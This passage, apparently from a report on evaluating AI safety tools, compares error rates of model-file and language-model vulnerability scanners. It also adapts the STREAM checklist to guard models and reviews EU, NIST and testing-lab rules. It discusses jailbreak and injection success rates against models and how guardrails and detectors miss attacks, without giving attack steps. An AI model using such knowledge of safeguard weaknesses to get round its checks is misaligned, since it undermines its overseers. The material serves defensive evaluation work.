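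| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Malicious, caught | Malicious, missed | Malicious, never read | Harmless files flagged, of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 76 | 7 | 9 | 4.9 percent |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 84 | 0 | 8 | 28.7 percent |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 82 | 1 | 9 | 99.5 percent |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 percent |

ModelScan's published miss rate is 8.4 percent, or 7 of the 83 malicious files it read. A user who loads whatever the scanner doesn't flag would also load the 9 malicious files it failed to read, which raises the miss rate to 16 of 92, or 17.4 percent. Counted the same way, PickleScan's miss rate rises from 0 to 8.7 percent. A user could instead refuse every unread file, but ModelScan also failed to read about 209 harmless files, so its false-positive rate would rise from 4.9 to about 26 percent.

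The same paper reports a wrong miss rate for a preliminary test because of its choice of denominator. ModelScan read two malicious files in that test and missed both, a miss rate of 100 percent. The summary row lists 0.4 percent, which is the two misses divided by all 499 files that ModelScan read, nearly all of them harmless.

The benchmark is also harder than ordinary use. Of its 1,051 files, 715 came from the researchers' study of where scanners fail, including the 685 files without a valid Hugging Face result and 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The other 336 came from an earlier collection, and ModelScan read all but two. The 79 percent coverage in the table therefore describes files that the researchers picked partly because scanners had trouble with them. This selection also favours DITTO in the comparison.

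Fickling's F1 score was 0.147, lower than the 0.161 that a program flagging every file in the benchmark would have scored. It did poorly because its default approved list contains only a few built-in Python functions, while nearly every real model needs functions from machine-learning libraries.

The earlier collection comes from *PickleBall* (2025), which tested ModelScan on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. ModelScan missed 9 of the malicious files (10.7 percent) and flagged 16 of the harmless ones (6.3 percent). Another scanner, ModelTracer, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious files. Both scanners would probably miss a larger share of malicious files in general, because scanners had originally found 82 of the 84. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 files labeled malicious and found it harmless.

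Even with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent, most flags would be wrong if malicious files were rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious and DITTO caught all of them, about one flag in eight would be correct. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found none malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function also found in attacks.

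### Planted flaws and known-clean samples

Inspecting those 21 files gives evidence only about positive predictive value. Nobody inspected the 5,840 files that Hugging Face had labelled "safe", so the sample can't show how many of them were malicious.

Reviewing a scanner's list of findings can establish its positive predictive value, but not its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a scanner lists 30 problems in an application and a reviewer confirms 24 of them, for a positive predictive value of 80 percent. The scanner's sensitivity is also 80 percent if the application has 30 real flaws, but only 10 percent if it has 240, and the list doesn't show how many there are. Specificity is unknown too, because the list doesn't include the harmless items that the scanner correctly passed.

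Testers can fill the gap by planting flaws. If they put 40 malicious files among a company's models and the scanner finds 34, its sensitivity to files of that kind is 85 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 71 to 93 percent. Testers can measure specificity with files known to be clean. If the scanner flags none of 300 clean files, its false-positive rate on similar files is probably below 1 percent.

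Even a single clean sample can be useful. JFrog describes a file on Hugging Face, with a name beginning "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN", that somebody uploaded as a test and the site's scanners at the time flagged as unsafe. JFrog used the example to promote its own scanner, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes as built to reduce false positives. But in the experiment with 11 files, JFrog's scanner was the one that rated the two harmless files "Unsafe", while Protect AI's rated them only "Suspicious".

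Tests with planted flaws measure a scanner's sensitivity only to the kinds of flaw the testers thought of. A vendor who knows the planted files can also add them to the scanner's rules, which is the same problem as contamination in guard models. Testers should therefore keep some files secret and replace them regularly.

Two very simple stand-ins for a model can expose gross errors in a language-model scanner. One is a program that answers every prompt with a plain refusal, so nearly every weakness the scanner reports is a false alarm. The other is a model trained to comply with everything, so most of the replies the scanner marks as safe are failures it missed. Unlike either stand-in, a real model often mixes refusal with help, so a detector that does well on both may still do badly on real replies.

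### How often the detectors are wrong

The first hands-on comparison of these scanners, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), found large detector errors. The team ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37 percent of successful attacks. One detector treated the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

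The four scanners also produced very different results for the same model. The reported success rates for jailbreaks against GPT-4o were 55 percent with garak, 49 percent with CyberSecEval, 9 percent with PyRIT and 8 percent with Giskard. The scanners use different prompts and detectors, so all four figures could be correct. But a company that ran only Giskard would have thought the model far safer than a company that ran only garak would have.

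Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's detectors the most reliable. Some margins of error behind this ranking look like misprints, such as 0.1 percent for a group of 20 prompts. If these are fractions printed as percentages, that margin is 10 percent and PyRIT's lead is smaller.

These versions of the scanners are now old, but a later study of garak found the same weakness. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each. They scored the same replies with garak's default detectors, which mostly match words and patterns, and with a language-model judge. The verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

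To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories. The default detectors agreed with it 72 percent of the time and the judge 89 percent. The table gives figures for some of these categories.

| Category | Default detector, accuracy (%) | Language-model judge, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0 | 93.7 |
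| Malware generation | 20.7 | 95.3 |
| Encoded prompts | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Replay of leaked text | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Invented software packages | 90.3 | 96.3 |

An accuracy of 2 percent is far worse than guessing, so the default detector and GPT-5.2 were probably applying opposite definitions of a hit. Part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from a failure to read the replies. GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect reference standard. It agreed with one human labeller, the paper's first author, on 93 percent of 200 replies, and it may share blind spots with another language model. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed hits, which make a model look safe, from false ones, which waste the developer's time.

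garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* reports precision and recall for each detector tested on labelled replies, and notes that some detectors have not yet been tested this way. According to garak's *Reporting*, a scan's confidence intervals allow for detector errors where the project has measured them, and otherwise assume a perfect detector. Suppose a detector misses 37 percent of successful attempts and records no hits in 100 independent attempts. Assuming a perfect detector would give an upper limit of about 3 percent on the success rate, but allowing for the misses raises it to 4.8 percent.

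### What a scan report should state

A report should give the scanner's version and the date of its rules. A file that passed Protect AI's commercial scanner in October 2024 had not gone through the four detection modules that Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists as new. If a scanner relies on a language model, the report should name that model too. DITTO normally uses a DeepSeek model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when run with GPT-4.1-nano instead, and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

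**Coverage and skipped items.** The report should name the formats or attack categories the scanner tested, and give separate counts of the items it skipped and the items it failed on. For a language-model scanner, failures include replies the detector couldn't score. garak counts these replies separately and leaves them out of the success rate.

**Error rates.** The report should give the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each category, with the source of the labels, or say that nobody has measured these rates.

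**Repeat runs.** If an attack works on one reply in five, a single attempt has an 80 percent chance of finding nothing, and five independent attempts have a 33 percent chance. For this reason, garak reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of prompts that succeeded at least once in a given number of attempts.

A scan result should have an expiry date, and it should expire sooner if the model changes at all or a new version of the scanner is released. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that no garak score is stable over time, and that the same model will most likely score worse on a newer version of garak. Users should compare these scores only between runs with the same garak version and settings.

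Protect AI's *ModelScan* page already contains much of this information. It says the tool "supports any Pickle derived format and many others", gives a table of formats, and says this support "protects you" when using PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries. A fuller statement for version 0.8.8 might read as follows. The scan of 12 files and the 30-day limit are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
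| Tool and rules | ModelScan 0.8.8, default settings; the page gives no separate date for the rules |
| Job | Finds known unsafe operations in model files without loading them; does not test how the model behaves |
| Formats covered | Pickle and its relatives (cloudpickle, dill, joblib), TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras H5 and Keras V3; TensorFlow and H5 files need extra components |
| Formats not covered | Any other format, including skops |
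| This scan | 12 files: 9 read, 2 skipped as unsupported, 1 failed (names attached) |
| Error rates, pickle files | In a test by Qin and colleagues of the latest version in 2026, missed 7 of 83 malicious files read and flagged about 37 of 750 harmless ones; 218 more files not read |
| Error rates, other formats | Not measured in that test |
| Repeat runs | One; the tool gave the same results each time in that test |
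| Result | No known unsafe operation in the 9 files read; no result for the other 3 |
| Valid until | 30 days from the scan, or the next ModelScan release or change to a file, if sooner |

Protect AI wouldn't have to build much to produce this. ModelScan already returns different codes for a scan that found nothing, a scan that failed and a scan that received no supported files. It can also list the files it skipped, but only if the user asks. When a folder contains both supported and unsupported files, only that list would show which files a clean result doesn't cover, so it should appear by default.

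### Finding problems and certifying safety

Scanner maintainers can object that all this is too much to expect of a tool for finding problems. The garak *FAQ* describes the tool as a way to discover situations where a model produces unwanted output. It answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and adds that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared.

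This is a good answer for a developer looking for faults to fix. If garak finds a prompt that makes a customer-service bot reveal private data, the developer can repeat the prompt, confirm the failure and repair it. The finding is just as useful whether garak finds 90 percent of such failures or 10 percent. A project run partly by volunteers would also add probes more slowly if each one needed a validation study.

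The answer is weaker when the tool also produces grades. garak rates results from 1 to 5. *Calibration* explains how garak compares a model with a changing group of others, so a model can get a good relative score on a test that nearly all of them fail. The project also offers a single overall score for users who must have one. It warns that relying on this score instead of the full results is a security risk, but someone who sees only "4.2 out of 5" on a slide won't see the warning.

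Hugging Face has a similar mismatch between its documentation and its labels. The site labels a file that passes its scan "Safe", but its *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust, and Protect AI quotes the site's admission that its check is "not 100% foolproof". Trail of Bits, which makes a competing scanner, uploaded a malicious test file that the site didn't detect. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), it also judged the site's warning tags not effective enough. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models said a site with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading shared models. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but it suggests that people treat scanning as reassurance.

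A maintainer who reports a problem needs evidence only of that problem. A site that presents an empty scan result as a reason to load a file implies that the scanner missed nothing, and it needs coverage and error rates to support that. A site without those figures can still describe its results more accurately. For example, Hugging Face could have labelled the two skops files "not scanned" without detecting anything new.

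## STREAM and other reporting rules for AI evaluations

AI companies have largely chosen what to report about their tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, much as a scanner's maintainers choose what to publish about its errors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for those reports. The checklist is limited to benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so it concerns what a model can do rather than how well a safety tool stops it. Most of its items still suit safety tools, but none cover false positives.

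### How STREAM works

AI companies publish a model report, also called a system card, with many new models. STREAM is based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors, for the parts of these reports that deal with weapons. The three lead authors each extended the checklist, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

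The checklist has 28 items. A developer earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum requirement and a full point for also providing further details. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point for also stating how many times it ran the test.

Information counts only if it is in the model report. A company that cites a published benchmark but omits the original paper's human scores gets no credit for them. Safety tools need the same rule, because a buyer shouldn't have to piece a claim together from a product page, a manual and a conference paper. A company may withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

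Like STARD-AI, STREAM covers only the reporting of an evaluation, not its quality. Even as a measure of reporting, the total score is easy to misread. A report that fully satisfies 10 of 20 items and ignores the rest scores 10, as does one that partly satisfies all 20. Every item also has the same weight, so leaving out the number of questions lowers the score as much as leaving out how long the safety team had to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must get full marks on every item to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise it.

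### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports that predate the standard. The models are now old, but the reports were among the most detailed of their time.

| Model report | Evaluation | Items at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55 percent) |
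| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 (36 percent) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 (48 percent) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported evaluation | 5 of 19 (26 percent) |

A report that combined the best treatment of each item from the three reports would have fully satisfied 8 of 23 items, partly satisfied 8 and missed 7. (The 28 items come to 23 when alternatives are counted once, since a test normally has either human or automated grading, and either has a human baseline or doesn't.) The missed items included an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

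The version of a test can determine whether the results show an improvement between models. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI named the version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later.

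The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison may overstate the model's ability.

All three graders had helped to write STREAM. For most evaluations, two of them graded separately before the group discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object. Their paper explains how they settled disagreements but doesn't report a figure for how closely they agreed, which STREAM calls for when people grade a test.

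### Which items carry over to safety tools

The table covers all 28 items in order. The right-hand column suggests how a developer could use each one for a guard model, monitor or scanner.

| STREAM item | Use for a safety tool |
|---|---|
| Capability tested and threat model | Keep; add the unsafe inputs or actions the tool covers |
| Scores that would show the capability is present or absent | Change to error rates that would count as failure |
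| Example question and answer | Keep; show a missed attack and a false alarm |
| Number of questions | Keep; count safe and unsafe cases separately |
| Answer format, scoring, departures from the usual method | Keep; define a successful attack |
| Origin and checking of the answer key | Keep, as the reference standard |
| Human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed (3 items) | Keep, for the people who labelled the cases |
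| Automated grader: model, instructions, checks on its grades (3 items) | Keep; say whether the tool uses the same model |
| Model version | Keep; name the tool's version and the model it protects |
| Safeguards active, and attempts to get past them | Keep |
| Methods for drawing out the model's full ability | Change to methods for attacking the tool |
| Summary scores | Change to sensitivity and specificity at a stated cutoff |
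| Uncertainty and number of runs | Keep |
| Results under other conditions | Keep; include results with the tool off |
| Human baseline: participants, scores, conditions (3 items) | Keep where the tool replaces human reviewers |
| Reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison (2 items) | Keep; compare with a simple filter |
| Conclusion and the evidence for it | Keep |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Keep |
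| Expected performance in the coming months | Change to how long the result should hold as attacks improve |
| Time to consider the results before release | Optional for a small developer |
| Disagreements about the results | Keep |

So much carries over because half-hearted testing makes the product look safer in both cases. A model looks harmless if testers don't try hard to bring out its abilities, and a guard model looks strong if they don't try hard to beat it.

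The largest gap is that STREAM does not cover false positives. It did not need to, because a dangerous-capability benchmark contains no harmless cases for a tool to block. A vendor could satisfy all 28 original items when reporting on a filter that blocks every prompt, and truthfully report a sensitivity of 100 percent.

STREAM only partly covers the attacker's resources. The developer must name the type of actor, and STREAM's sample text describes a small group of novices with about $15,000. For full credit, the developer must also describe how rigorously testers tried to get past the safeguards, for example by giving the hours spent. But no item covers what attackers know about the tool, how many attempts they get or whether they adapt to it. The UK AI Security Institute's template covers threat actors and assumptions, so a vendor could use the two together.

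Under STREAM, a developer also lists the safeguards that were active, but this doesn't show what each one did. Suppose a product has an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, and 2 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The input filter may have stopped 990 attacks or only 10, and a company that wants to put that filter in front of a different model needs to know how many it stopped.

STREAM has no item for timeouts and unreadable replies either. It asks who wrote the answer key but not who paid for the test.

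### Results with and without the tool

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards, then test whether the safeguards work. This would improve almost any claim about a safety tool. Without the first result, nobody knows how much harm an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

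Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four older models. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 percent of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50 percent of dangerous requests and o1 with under 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15 percent, but they answered only 55 and 45 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. On compliance alone, o1 looks similar to those two, although it could give more help to someone who defeated its safeguards. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. These questions measure knowledge reasonably well, but they don't show how an unguarded model would answer a real request for help.

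For a safety tool, the proposal means running the same attacks with the tool on and off:

Share of successful attacks prevented = 1 − (success rate with the tool / success rate without it)

Suppose two vendors each report that 1 percent of attacks succeed against their product. If 20 percent succeeded without the first vendor's tool, it prevented 95 percent of those. If only 1.25 percent succeeded without the second vendor's tool, it prevented 20 percent of those. The success rate without the tool was also low in Anthropic's commissioned injection test, so the result of zero is little evidence about auto mode.

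Testers need to take care when creating the unguarded version of a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored better with safeguards than without them on two chemistry and biology tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable. If the safeguard is a separate filter, testers can avoid this problem by switching off the filter without changing the model.

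Some companies now publish results both with and without safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives both success rates for injection attacks in coding, computer use and web browsing. Samadi warns that when a company publishes only the result with safeguards, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it.

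### What the EU AI Act requires

STREAM is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some disclosures compulsory for high-risk AI systems. The Act's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose and its expected accuracy, with the metrics. The instructions must also cover robustness, cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or either of these. *Article 15* also requires accuracy to be declared, and it requires systems to withstand outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to make the model err.

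The duty to state foreseeable circumstances is the most useful part. If its detector counted as high-risk, a company in Workado's position would have had to state that accuracy drops sharply outside academic text. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, includes uses that appear in sales materials, so a provider can't easily advertise a broad use and validate only a narrow one. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, providers should also communicate performance without misleading statements, though recitals explain a law and don't create duties.

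The two articles are much vaguer than STREAM about the evidence. They don't set a sample size, and they don't require a confidence interval or separate figures for the two error rates. A provider must consider attacks but doesn't have to say how skilled or well funded it assumed the attacker to be. The information also goes to the organisations that use the system, and they may receive it only after they have bought the system.

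European standards bodies are late in supplying the technical detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Partly because of this delay, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 13 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

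Many safety tools will probably never fall under these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponement, also narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A filter that keeps a shop's chatbot from swearing, for example, is unlikely to qualify.

The same regulation affects some guardrails sooner, through a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals give prompt guardrails and content filters as examples. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output, even when users try foreseeable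 workarounds that need no significant technical modification. This rough threat model includes a user who rewords a prompt and probably excludes one who retrains the model. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so providers will need evidence of their own.

### Guidance from NIST and other governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no equivalent rule for safety tools, but it is developing voluntary guidance on evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft's first practices are to define the evaluation's objective and then choose a benchmark that meets it. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, objects that it focuses on capabilities even though many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The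 comment urges NIST to widen the scope because accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective.

Another NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for some questions being harder than others, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. A mixed model could also help when testers run the same attack on a safety tool many times, because it can allow for the similarity between runs. In late November, NIST requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on a kind of study that STREAM leaves out.

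International guidance has the same gap. A best-practice document from the evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a more general document from the Canadian government department ISED, tells evaluators to state the intent of a test and the contexts of use it should inform. Such a statement would be a good first line for a report on any safety tool.

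### Who designs the test and who pays for it

Buyers of security software often rely on outside testing laboratories. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one such laboratory, NSS Labs, published a white paper on testing AI guardrails, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5, which sells software for managing and protecting network traffic, contributed security expertise. All three supporters sell AI guardrails.

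The paper's framework covers detecting threats in inputs, controlling the data that leaves in outputs, and safeguarding agents. The paper calls for independent, adversarial tests that are close to real use. Knowles gives no product scores. She reports the paper's claim that many business AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, but not how many systems, which attacks or what failure rate. A buyer can plan a test with the framework but can't choose between F5 and Microsoft based on this claim.

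Vendors know how guardrails fail, so their help can improve a test. But it can also determine which tool ranks first, even if the laboratory measures everything correctly. If tool A stops 95 percent of hostile inputs and 60 percent of data leaks, while tool B stops 80 percent of hostile inputs and 85 percent of data leaks, their ranking depends on how much weight the test gives each category.

| Mix of test cases | Tool A | Tool B |
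|---|---|---|
| 80 percent hostile inputs, 20 percent leaks | 88 percent | 81 percent |
| Half and half | 77.5 percent | 82.5 percent |

The vendor of tool A could gain an advantage just by arguing for more input tests, and might sincerely believe that they matter more. Publishing a separate result for each area removes most of this advantage, because buyers can then weight the areas themselves.

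AI companies commented on drafts of STREAM, and its team adapted or removed items that the people it consulted considered too sensitive. That probably made companies more willing to use the standard, but it also gave them some influence over what they would have to disclose.

Antivirus testers had to deal with these conflicts long before AI guardrails existed. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing laboratories, has a standard for public tests. A laboratory that follows it gives public notice of its test plan before testing starts. The laboratory also commits to treating the products equally and to disclosing any known imbalance in the test design, any material conflict of interest, and how it funded the test. It may charge vendors for taking part, but not simply for having their products tested.

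Publishing test plans in advance makes it harder to hide bad results. Suppose a guardrail misses 20 percent of attacks, and its vendor commissions five honest laboratories to try 100 attacks each. The lowest of the five measured miss rates will be about 15 percent on average. If the vendor publishes only that result, it will mislead buyers even though it is real and comes from an independent laboratory. If all five test plans were public, buyers could ask about the other four results.

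Notice also gives a guardrail vendor time to prepare, since it can retrain its classifier on an announced type of attack within days. The laboratory should therefore publish the categories and the scoring but keep the prompts secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data they have not seen, although it starts with models that process images and text, not with guardrails.

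Rules for testers can cause conflict. In 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three security vendors, alleging that they had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow the standard. NSS Labs later dropped the case.

The word "independent" covers too many arrangements to be useful without details. In the injection test of auto mode, an outside firm wrote the attacks, but Anthropic commissioned the work and announced the result. A report should say who chose the attacks, who ran them, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

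### Costs to developers and buyers

Small developers can fairly object that they don't have the staff to report on 28 items. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the work close to what a rigorous evaluation already involves. They supply a three-page template and found that a few sentences are enough for many items. But this helps only developers who have done a rigorous evaluation. Two people who tried forty prompts on their own filter would have little to report for half of the items.

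European lawmakers accepted part of this objection, acknowledging that missing standards had made compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments simplify documentation for small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the EU still demands too much of high-risk systems and has only given itself more time.

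Vague claims also take up buyers' time. Suppose a vendor would need three days to write a full statement, and 200 companies are considering its guardrail. If each company spends a day finding out what the vendor's test covered, they spend 200 days in total on work the vendor could have done in three. Companies that can't spare the day will compare headline figures, which favours the vendor with the easiest test. For example, a vendor that reports stopping 70 percent of adaptive attacks will look worse than one that reports stopping 99 percent of a fixed list of attacks.

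Much of the burden comes from testing rather than reporting, because skilled attackers are expensive to find, while a vendor can write "not measured" for anything it didn't test. A fair rule would have every vendor describe the test it ran, including its size, its cases and who paid for it, and would require more tests only from vendors who make strong claims. The two people with forty prompts could comply in an afternoon, but a company that tells hospitals it blocks 99 percent of attacks would have to show how it tested that claim.

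A voluntary rule works badly for this purpose because a developer who writes "not measured" beside adaptive attacks looks worse than a competitor who leaves out the row. The honest developer can lose sales unless both have to fill in the row.
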